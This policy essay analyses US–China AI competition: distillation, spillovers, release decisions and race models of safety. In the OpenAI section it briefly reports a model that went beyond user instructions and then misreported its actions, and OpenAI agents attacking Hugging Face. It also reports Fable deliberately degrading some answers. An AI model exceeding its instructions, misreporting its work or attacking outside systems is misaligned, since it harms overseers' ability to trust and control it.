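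There are reasons to think that training on a stronger model's answers isn't enough to make a frontier model. Epoch AI points out that models generally learn to reason in many different settings through large amounts of trial and error, not just by imitation. Chinese developers therefore need their own training environments and the compute to use them. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have less need to experiment if they could get most of what they needed by copying.

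CNAS considers whether distillation explains why Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and technical tests than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Technical skills may be easier to extract from another model's answers. But Chinese companies may instead have spent their limited resources on skills that customers pay for, and CNAS concludes that outsiders can't tell the two explanations apart.

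### Published methods and hired staff

Developers can also copy a method without using the leader's model. Epoch AI gives AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, as one example. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth as much training compute as o1.

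In these cases, the leader's success also shows followers what is possible, even if the leader publishes no details. Once OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length worked, other companies could put their effort into that approach and drop less promising ones. However, a company that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps working.

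Methods also spread quickly within China. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Nathan Lambert wrote that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only six months, and that some had started serious work on their own models only after DeepSeek's success. These companies were partly catching up with DeepSeek rather than with OpenAI or Google. Even if the American frontier advanced more slowly, they would have just as much to learn from one another until they all reached the level of the best Chinese developer.

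Hiring seems to contribute less. Researchers move from leading companies to weaker ones and take their knowledge with them, but they also move in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. It suspects this is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a point of recruiting people trained in China.

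### Bought training material and help from American models

AI developers buy some of their training material from specialist companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize. These companies supply work by human experts or reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model can practice and get a score. CNAS describes the Chinese industry for such material as underdeveloped and thinks this may make Chinese companies more dependent on distillation. Schaeffer and tilmanr also list purchased environments among the things China gets from the United States.

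A slowdown might affect this trade less than it affects distillation, because a useful environment for training coding skills stays useful even if American models stop improving. But leading developers probably pay for the hardest new environments, and if they cut back their research, suppliers would have less reason to build them. A check that limits research compute would therefore affect this trade more than a test before release, which doesn't slow research.

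Chinese engineers also use American models as assistants, to write code or analyze experiments. This speeds up Chinese research, though it differs from distillation because nobody trains a new model on the answers. If AI comes to do most AI research, this could become the most important spillover. It would also become one of the easiest for the leader to limit, since a company can decide which of its models to sell.

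### Theft

Stealing a model's weights brings the follower level with that model immediately, whereas distillation and published methods close the gap gradually. In the catch-up example, theft cuts the ratio from 1.4 to 1. If the leader keeps growing at 1.0 a year, it regains most of its advantage within a year, with the ratio reaching 1.23 after six months and 1.33 after twelve. If the leader has halted, it does not regain its lead.

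AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a similar pattern: China steals American algorithms and finished models but never fully closes the gap, because it has less compute to build on them. The pattern wouldn't hold if the stolen model were itself a very good AI researcher, because the model would then raise *h* and the follower could keep more of what it had gained.

Stealing algorithms falls between the two cases. The thief still has to train a model, which takes time and compute, but can skip many failed experiments. It is hard to say how much theft speeds up China's progress, because there is little public evidence of what China is stealing now.

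### What Chinese developers contribute themselves

In April, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee on China that distillation campaigns were serious and should be prevented, but "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese developers. Chan attributes that progress to more efficient models, smuggled chips, access to computers abroad, distillation and other factors.

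Chinese developers have found several ways to make their models more efficient. DeepSeek developed an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) that needs less computing and memory for long texts, and Zhipu AI and other Chinese developers adopted it. Moonshot built a different version that can handle up to a million tokens at once. It also trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with unusually low-precision numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run. American companies also try to make their models more efficient, but Chan thinks this matters more to Chinese companies because they have fewer chips.

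*America First* says that several techniques pioneered in China are now central to the architecture of American models. Epoch AI mentions two important techniques that DeepSeek invented rather than copied from its rivals. One reduces the memory a model needs for its attention mechanism, and the other reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to the same question. DeepSeek published both, so developers anywhere could use them.

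American developers also use finished Chinese models. In July, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This mostly saves them money, and doesn't show that the strongest American models depend on Chinese ones. But this practice would help the United States if China overtook it. As the follower, the United States would then receive large spillovers of its own, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their weights.

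China also has plenty of skilled people. Chan notes that Chinese researchers' share at leading AI conferences reached as much as half in 2022. In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, skilled people raise both *h* and *c*, because a country needs them both to invent things and to understand what others have invented. A team good enough to improve on DeepSeek's attention mechanism is also good at learning from Claude's answers, so evidence that Chinese developers distill doesn't contradict evidence that they innovate.

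Still, the follower's home-grown progress is probably much slower than American progress. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with little compute to find new methods faster than developers with a lot of it. Most research compute goes into experiments, and some of the best ideas save more compute the larger the model is. Google developed the basic architecture of modern language models and OpenAI developed the first reasoning model, and both have a lot of compute, though a shortage of chips may also encourage cleverness.

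### Putting numbers on the home-grown rate

Nobody has measured *h*, but existing estimates give some idea of its size. Parrack estimated that a leading American company may do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart at equal capability. The equation has no spillovers at equal capability, so this would put *h* at about 53% of the American pace. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumed, a nine-to-one American advantage in compute would put *h* at about a third.

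AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, which also implies a value for *h*. China's pace would fall during that year as China ran out of American work to learn from, and would reach *h* by the time the two countries were level. The table shows the result of using this estimate in the catch-up equation, with the American growth rate again set at 1.0 a year. It covers AI Futures Project's range for the present lag and shows what would happen if the United States then slowed by 30%.

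| Present lag | Chinese home-grown rate, as share of US rate | Lag after US slows by 30% | US advantage before slowing | US advantage after slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7% | 4.1 months | 40% | 27% |
| 6 months | 24% | 5.7 months | 65% | 39% |
| 8 months | 46% | 6.0 months | 95% | 42% |

In all three cases China stays behind, and the lag falls by two months at most. The advantage in capability falls much more, by between a third and more than half, because a six-month lag behind a slower leader represents less progress. A government that wants time to react before China gets a dangerous capability should care about the lag, while one worried about military superiority should care about the advantage in capability.

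The home-grown rate in the table ranges from 7% to 46%, although the time needed after a halt is always a year. With that time fixed, a shorter lag today implies that China depends more on American work. These rates are no more reliable than the one-year guess behind them, but they fit reasonably well with the 33% and 53% from the comparisons of research speed.

If *h* is below about half the American rate, most of the checks now being discussed would not let China overtake. A test that stopped all other work for one month in every five would slow American progress by a fifth, and a waiting period of a few weeks would slow it less. A 15% cap on research compute is a closer case, because it might initially cut research to slightly less than half speed. A full pause would bring the American rate below any plausible value of *h*, so China would overtake if the pause lasted long enough.

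These comparisons treat *h* as constant, but it probably isn't. More Chinese chips would raise it, and so would Chinese models that could do more of the research themselves. A slower American frontier would allow more time for both. An estimate of *h* from 2026 is therefore less reliable the longer a check is meant to last.

### What measurement would settle it

The decisive experiment for measuring distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and compare the results. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they don't have access to the developer's starting model, its private training data or the distilled data. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars now and perhaps more than $1 billion by 2027. Chinese companies could run a smaller version themselves, and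 may well have done so, but they have little reason to publish the results.

CNAS suggests running smaller controlled experiments and studying more closely what Chinese engineers say about their own work. Both would improve the estimates for distillation, but the methods change quickly. Using an American model to grade short answers may help much less than using it to grade weeks of programming. Even a perfect estimate for one model would leave out the other spillovers.

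Estimating *h* and *c* together would require measuring how fast Chinese models improve when the supply of American work changes. Suppose American companies blocked most distillation while Chinese developers kept the same amount of compute. If Chinese progress slowed sharply over the following year, spillovers must have been large, but if it hardly slowed, China was more independent than the American accusations imply. Progress would have to be measured with private tests, since developers can tune distilled models to do well on public ones.

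A crackdown on distillation began in 2026, but Chinese companies were also under pressure from export controls on chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the two together could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If that happens, we won't be able to tell from the lag alone which of the two was responsible, but we might by comparing Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed almost 200 times as many distillation exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek, so if distillation matters a great deal, Alibaba should slow down more than DeepSeek when it ends. This assumes that both lose a similar share of their chips and that Alibaba doesn't start distilling from DeepSeek instead.

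## What leaders release and what they keep inside

Chinese developers can distill only from models they can access, so American developers control part of the spillover when they decide whom to serve. A developer can release a finished model to anyone who pays, restrict it to approved customers, or use it only internally. It can also publish the weights, a form of general release that it can't reverse.

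### The release decision

Releasing a model brings in sales and builds a reputation that attracts customers, investors and staff. The gain in sales is only what the new model adds, because the developer could have kept selling its previous one. The developer also has to pay for safeguards and tests, may be liable if someone misuses the model, and makes the model easier for rivals to copy.

The table uses invented numbers to show how a check can change the decision. The model would be on the market for four months before a better one replaced it, and each test costs $50 million.

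| Millions of dollars (invented) | General release | Restricted access | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales and reputation, after computing costs | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Expected liability | −150 | −30 | 0 |
| Loss from copying | −450 | −30 | 0 |
| Safeguards | −100 | −40 | 0 |
| **Net gain with no check** | **300** | **200** | **0** |
| Net gain with a one-month test for general release only | 150 | 200 | 0 |
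| Net gain with a one-month test for any release | 150 | 90 | 0 |
| Net gain with a three-month test for any release | −50 | −30 | 0 |

Without a required test, the developer chooses general release. A one-month test removes a quarter of the sales, but also a quarter of the liability and copying, since there is less time for either. The developer switches to restricted access if the test applies only to general release, but still chooses general release if the test applies to both. A test longer than two and a half months makes both kinds of release unprofitable, so the developer keeps the model in-house.

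In this example, a month's delay costs the developer more than the test itself. If the test ran while the company was still preparing its safeguards, it would cost little more than $50 million, and general release would remain the best choice.

The developer also counts only its own losses from copying. If a Chinese company distills Anthropic's model and takes customers from OpenAI, Anthropic has no financial reason to care. Companies may therefore release more than a government concerned mainly with the national lead would want. Competition encourages release too, because a company that keeps its best model internal may lose existing customers to a rival that releases its own.

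### Rules on release, internal use and training

The gap between internal and public models is the time between a developer starting to use a model and the public getting access to it. A check can widen or narrow this gap, depending on which activity it restricts.

| What the rule restricts | Gap between internal and public models | What followers can distill |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Wider | Less, or later |
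| Internal use | Narrower, or reversed | More, or sooner |
| Training | About the same in months | Weaker models |

A rule that delays releases lets the leader's research continue while followers wait for the models. In the main example of the catch-up equation, the follower settles four months behind the leader. If the follower learned only from released models and a law delayed every release by a month, it would settle four months behind the leader's public models and five months behind its internal ones. The American lead would grow by a month, but a comparison of public models would not show it.

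In practice the gain would be smaller, because Chinese developers also learn from published methods and perhaps from theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight. Keeping a model off the market stops customers from distilling it but does not protect the weights from hackers.

The public also learns less. Outside researchers can't test an unreleased model, and businesses and governments have less time to prepare for what it can do. California receives summaries of internal risks, but these are a poor substitute for letting thousands of people try the model.

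A rule on internal use, by contrast, gives a company more reason to sell access to a new model. Chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time, so selling access means giving up some research. That loss is smaller if staff may not yet use the new model for research. Under a 60-day waiting period that covered only internal use, a company could sell a model from the first day while its own researchers still worked with the old one.

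AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and welcomes it because society would see new models before they sped up AI research. But engineers at rival companies could then use a new American model for their research before the company that made it could. That company might prevent some of this by limiting how much the model helps with AI research.

The length of the wait also matters. AI Futures Project suggests companies might have to wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. If Chinese developers stayed four to eight months behind and had no such rule, they could build an equally good model and use it for research one to five months before the American company could use its own. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be too short for this to happen if AI Futures Project's estimate of the present lag is right.

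Requiring companies to spend a certain share of their compute on customers would also tend to make them release models. A company that spent 19% of its compute on customers, as in Larsen and Dean's example, would have to spend more than three times as much on them to reach AI Futures Project's 70%. It would probably lower its prices or relax its usage limits, and either would make distillation cheaper. However, it could meet the requirement with older models, so the rule wouldn't necessarily make it release its newest one.

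AI Futures Project also proposes barring companies from training on customers' data, which would remove one of the benefits of a release. Companies would have to publish most of the code and results from the compute reserved for safety research. This is meant to discourage them from using that compute to improve capabilities, since competitors would get the results for free, but it would also give the results to Chinese developers.

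A rule on training, such as a cap on research compute, slows progress on both internal and public models. Followers have less to distill because leaders have developed less, and the public stays about as well informed as before. It is the only one of the three rules that directly reduces what a thief could take.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic has used all three options for closely related models. In April 2026, it gave a handful of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview and delayed a wider release because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic described this version, Claude Fable 5, as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Claude Mythos 5, released at the same time, is the same model without some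 of Fable's limits.

The current versions work in a similar way. When safeguards flag a question about hacking or biology, Fable 5.2 often passes it to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. These safeguards therefore do little to limit most other customers, including developers who want to distill general coding or scientific skill from Fable.

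Anthropic has other defenses against copying. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 doesn't respond to prompts meant for distillation and gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Fear of copying seems to have led Anthropic to limit what Fable does for customers, but Anthropic still sold the model.

The government soon interrupted the release with an export control on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, not only foreign nationals. Access returned on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity.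 The Commerce Department kept the option of restoring the restrictions.

In July, Anthropic was short of compute and planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use. It then reversed the plan and included the model in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, from Moonshot's Kimi K3. He also wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve the extra demand. If Kimi K3 did contribute and Anthropic did cut back on training, competition from a follower would have helped to widen access to the leader's model and slow the leader's research a little.

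Safety therefore best explains the restricted access in April. An export control best explains the suspension in June, and compute costs best explain the plan to limit subscriptions in July. Each of the three lasted only weeks or months.

### OpenAI's cancelled release

OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 suggest that a dangerous ability won't stop a company from releasing a model if it trusts its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. The company released it broadly on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

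OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests where people tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which would make the model less valuable to customers.

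On September 28, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, while IANS and others reported a cancellation. The difference matters to customers and distillers only if the same version comes out later.

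OpenAI said it held the model back for safety, and that was probably the main reason. No law required it to, and fear of copying is an unlikely reason because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. OpenAI also gave up less by holding it back than it would have with a first release, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was only 25 days old. Concern for its reputation may have contributed too, since AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day and companies were under pressure over the misuse of their models.

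OpenAI also requires safeguards for models it uses internally, because a model that takes unauthorized actions can do harm inside the company too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, and it didn't restart one large reinforcement learning run until August 28. These pauses also slowed development of its internal models, which a law that only delays sales wouldn't do.

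### The withheld cryptography methods

Sometimes a company withholds discoveries made with its models. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, have restricted access to the findings, and have tightened security around their most capable models.

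The companies appear to have kept the methods secret for security reasons rather than commercial ones. Anthropic had recently published unrelated papers on lattice cryptography, a newer type that the companies say these weaknesses don't affect. It would probably have withheld those papers too if it had mainly wanted to hide its models' mathematical abilities from rivals. The companies consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, but they did not say that any law required this secrecy.

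Followers still learn from the announcement that AI can find such weaknesses, and that may be enough to persuade them to look. The companies accepted this risk because organizations need time to replace vulnerable systems, and they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy may therefore give defenders some time, but the companies don't seem to expect the secrecy to last.

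### Late launches in Europe

Law has played a much clearer part in Europe, mostly through older privacy and competition rules rather than the AI Act. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to work with competitors' products.

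In 2024, Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its open-weight Llama models to developers based in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for such decisions, since disappointed customers may then pressure the regulator. But Meta offered the same models for free elsewhere, so cost and fear of copying are poor explanations for the refusal.

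These delays had little effect on followers outside Europe. A Chinese developer could distill from a model on sale in the United States whether or not Europeans could buy it, and could download Llama's weights from anywhere. A regional release rule therefore deprives local customers of access without reducing spillovers much. A rule can widen the gap between internal and public models everywhere only if it applies in a market too important for the developer to skip, or in the country where the developer is based.

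### Why followers release open weights

A follower has less to lose than the leader by giving its model away. Customers who need the best model will buy the leader's anyway, and the leader has little to gain from copying a weaker one. Publishing the weights attracts users and attention, and outside programmers improve the tools that work with the model. It also suits a Chinese developer that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own hardware. Companies that don't want to send their data to China may be willing to use a Chinese model in their own data centers.

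These reasons become weaker as a follower catches up, because its best model is then worth selling and the former leader has more to learn from it. If a Chinese company overtook the American leaders, it might stop publishing the weights of its strongest models just when they were most useful to the United States.

A cautious leader can leave followers an opening, if only a brief one. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were public. Moonshot released Kimi K2 that same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI published its model in early August, so the second delay lasted less than a month.

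Followers can serve the leader's customers for some kinds of work but not others. Amazon (2026) compared leading models when it launched its own, and ran many of the tests itself. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2%. On FrontierSWE, a harder programming test, Kimi scored 29.3 and Fable 69.9. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. A customer with ordinary programming work could switch to Kimi and lose little, but a customer that needs an agent to work alone for days has no comparable Chinese alternative.

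Followers are therefore most likely to win customers who need routine work done, and many of those customers would choose them for their low prices even if the leader released everything. Security researchers are a possible exception. They don't have to apply for access to a model with public weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is good at hacking despite Moonshot's changes to its training. Some researchers may prefer a slightly weaker model that answers every question to a stronger one that passes their questions to another system.

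Government restrictions may do more lasting damage than a company's own caution. After Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, some European lawmakers called its power to do so a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI, Sobhan reported. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, probably too short for most businesses to replace the models. But the risk of another suspension gives foreign customers a reason to keep a downloadable model in reserve, and the best downloadable model is Chinese.

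### What Amazon's Ergo shows

American developers that trail the frontier have similar reasons to publish weights. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, when the model was about six months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. Amazon said customers want control over their AI and the option to run it on their own hardware. Companies also see open-weight models as a way to limit their AI costs, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026).

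Amazon can also make money from a free model. It rents out computers, and it has optimized Ergo for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Anyone can download the weights, but many businesses will find it easier to pay Amazon to run them. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on its cloud service, according to Paul's *Amazon launches Ergo* (2026). Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 for the same amounts. Anthropic earns its money mainly by selling access to its models, so it would lose much more by giving its best one away.

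Amazon's open-weight model Ergo gives businesses an American alternative when the leaders' models are too expensive or too restricted, but it is weaker. It solved 65% of the tasks on one of Amazon's internal programming tests, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If a check stopped the leaders from releasing their newest models, their customers would therefore not automatically switch to Chinese models. Some would choose Ergo, and others would stay with the leaders' older models.

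Open releases by companies in the leading country can also undo part of what a leader gains by restricting access. Chinese developers can download Amazon's Ergo, study it and train on its answers without using fake accounts. The license requires users to follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy, but this is hard to enforce once people run the model on their own machines.

For now, the best Chinese developers probably have little to learn from Ergo's answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's comparison, though Ergo won on all three internal ones. Chinese developers may learn more from Ergo's efficiency, since it finished Amazon's programming tasks in two thirds of the time Kimi took, at slightly lower cost. The spillover would be much larger if an American company published weights close to the frontier. A release rule that covered only closed models, as the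 current federal testing framework does, would not prevent that.

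## How checks on the leader change the effort on both sides

Developers decide how much to spend on research, and how careful to be, partly based on what their rivals are doing, so a check on the leader can change how hard both sides try. A follower that sees a chance of winning may try harder, while one that expects to face the same check when it reaches the front may try less. Estimates of how far a check sets the leader back usually assume that neither side changes its effort.

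### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single-round AI race. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Imagine a leader with a capability of 1.0 and a follower with 0.7 that puts no effort into safety, where any safety effort is subtracted from capability. If a law requires the leader to put 0.2 into safety, the leader still wins by 0.8 to 0.7, but if it requires 0.5, the follower wins by 0.7 to 0.5. The leader stays ahead of this follower as long as the required effort is less than its lead of 0.3.

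But a follower may not want to win that way, because an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is as bad for the follower as for everyone else. How much safety the follower gives up depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

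If both sides know that the lead is Δ, the follower can beat a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the follower has no reason to cut that far as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can therefore keep its safety as high as 0.3 and still win. With an enmity of 0.5, it can go as high as 0.6, because the follower would have to accept a 70% risk of disaster to win. The leader would then stay in front at the required safety level of 0.5, where it lost the earlier race.

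The leader would choose Δ/*e* even without a law, since more safety would lose the race and less would add risk for no benefit. In this model, a law that binds only the leader therefore either changes nothing or makes it lose the race. A national law can be useful, however, when the leader's closest rival is in the same country. If two American companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.95, a Chinese one has 0.7 and enmity is 1, competition from the second American company limits the leader to a safety level of 0.05. A law that required both American companies to reach almost 0.3 would still leave the leader ahead of the Chinese company.

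This resembles the real situation. In September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied on the Intelligence Index, nine points above the best Chinese open-weight models, so each company had good reason to worry about the other more than about China.

### What rivals know about each other

Some checks also change what developers know by requiring companies to publish information about their models. Armstrong and colleagues found that this information can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

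| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When both teams know their positions, the risk comes mainly from close races, in which the leader can take few safety precautions without losing its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies the same problem and finds that rivals can relax if they learn they are far apart, but have a reason to cut corners on safety if they learn they are close.

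The choice of benchmark could therefore affect how careful AI developers are. The gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models was three points on the Intelligence Index in July and eighteen in December, partly because the tests had changed. A government that believed the July figure would see much less room for safety than one that believed the December figure. Disclosure laws probably add little to this problem as long as they mostly cover models that anyone can test. Rivals would learn more from summary reports on internal models, but California has developers send those to the state.

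The follower's behavior may also depend on how far behind it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind. If this is also true of real developers, a check that narrowed the lead could make the follower more careful and the leader less careful. An idealized experiment is weak evidence about companies and governments, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer lead always makes a race safer.

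### Spillovers and a longer race

In the one-round model, the follower's capability stays at 0.7 whatever happens to the leader. In reality, a leader that makes less progress gives followers less to learn from. If the follower's capability falls by a fraction *k* of the leader's loss, a check that lowers the leader's capability by 0.5 lowers the follower's to 0.7 − 0.5*k*. The leader then stays ahead if *k* is more than 0.4.

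The AI Futures Project's guess about an American halt implied that China would slow down one third to two thirds as much as the United States. That range includes a *k* of 0.4, so we can't tell from the model whether such a large check would let China win the race. The smaller check of 0.2 is safe even if *k* is zero. This applies only to checks that slow the leader's research, because delaying a release affects followers differently.

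Another problem in a race with many rounds is that a check can slow the leader in every one. Suppose an unregulated follower moves 1.5 times as fast as a regulated leader and is 20 steps behind. If the leader has 60 steps left, the follower has 80. The follower wins because it covers those 80 steps in the time the leader covers about 53. But if the leader has only 30 steps left, the follower has 50, and the leader finishes first. At this ratio of speeds, the leader needs a lead of at least half its remaining distance.

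A leader can therefore bear the same check more easily late in a race than early in it. This assumes that the race has a finish line and that everyone knows where it is. If AI development has no finish line, a leader that is permanently slower than its follower will eventually lose its lead.

### When a rule improves a race

*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race with many rounds. Careful developers spend resources on safety in every round, while careless ones save those resources and move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever behavior is doing better.

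In a short race, most of the payoff comes from the final prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the prize is worth 10,000, each intermediate advance is worth 4, and safety precautions reduce the payoff by 1 per round. The prize averages 100 per round if the race lasts 100 rounds, far more than the advances are worth, but only 0.01 per round if it lasts a million.

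When the prize for winning outweighs the other payoffs, two thresholds determine whether a rule helps. Let *v* be a careless developer's speed divided by a careful developer's speed, and let *p* be the careless developer's risk of disaster. If *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*, developers as a group do better when everyone is careful. But a careful developer does better than a careless one against an even mix of careful and careless rivals only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). The second threshold is higher because a careless developer that escapes disaster takes the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it.

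If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers are careful without a law. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) concludes that this middle range needs regulation. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to the developers, and a penalty would hold back useful innovation. In very long races, developers can instead be too careful about small risks.

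A regulator that doesn't know the risk could easily punish the wrong behavior. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares penalties for all unsafe developers with penalties only for those that break a voluntary commitment. Penalizing only broken commitments greatly reduces unsafe behavior when the risk is moderate, without discouraging innovation when the risk is low. California's SB 53 is a little like this because it makes large developers follow safety frameworks they write themselves, though writing one is mandatory.

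These models probably understate the case for regulation in one respect, because they assume that a disaster harms only the careless developer that caused it. A serious AI accident would also harm people who had no part in the race. On the other hand, the models leave out national borders. If a penalty applies only to American developers, a careless foreign developer keeps its extra speed, and its success may encourage others to copy it.

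Developers may not slow down just because a technology is dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which the danger continues after companies stop improving the technology. Each company then compares the gain from the next step with the danger it adds, so a risk that is severe but no longer growing doesn't stop the race. A uniform increase in risk even prolongs the race, because companies with little future to protect have less to lose. By the same logic, a check that makes existing models safer could give developers a stronger reason to stop before the next dangerous step. If stopping removes the danger completely, however, higher risk always shortens the race.

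### Why close rivals try hardest

Economists have paid more attention to how much research companies do than to how safely they do it. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) described an inverted-U relationship, in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. Two companies with equally good products have to keep prices low, so a small improvement can greatly increase profits for the company that makes it. Economists call this escaping competition. A company that is behind has less to gain from catching up if doing so would only bring it into a price war.

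In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012) simulated an economy in which pairs of companies compete in this way. With full patent protection, two level companies each make about 0.35 innovations a year. When one company is a step ahead, it makes 0.29 and its follower makes 0.22. The level pair therefore innovates 37% more in total. It also moves the frontier 2.4 times as fast, because an innovation by either level company advances the frontier, whereas a follower's innovation only brings the follower level with the leader.

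A check that let China catch up could thus make both countries try harder and speed up the race it was meant to slow. A cap on research compute would limit the American response, but companies could still put more effort into better algorithms. The Chinese response might also be small, since developers that are short of chips can't do much more research even if they want to. The simulation describes ordinary industries, in which each innovation raises productivity by 5%, so its numbers don't apply to AI, though the direction of the effect is more likely to.

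### Rewards for a long lead

Acemoglu and Akcigit found that giving companies stronger patent protection the further ahead they are works better than weakening the patents of those far ahead, even though a large gap discourages research on both sides. Under the best version of this policy, patents expire at a rate of 0.71 a year for companies one step ahead and 0.08 for those two steps ahead, and never expire for those three or more steps ahead. Economic growth rises from 1.86% to 2.04% a year. The policy also motivates companies with short leads, because they hope to reach the secure position further ahead. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this effect a trickle-down of incentives.

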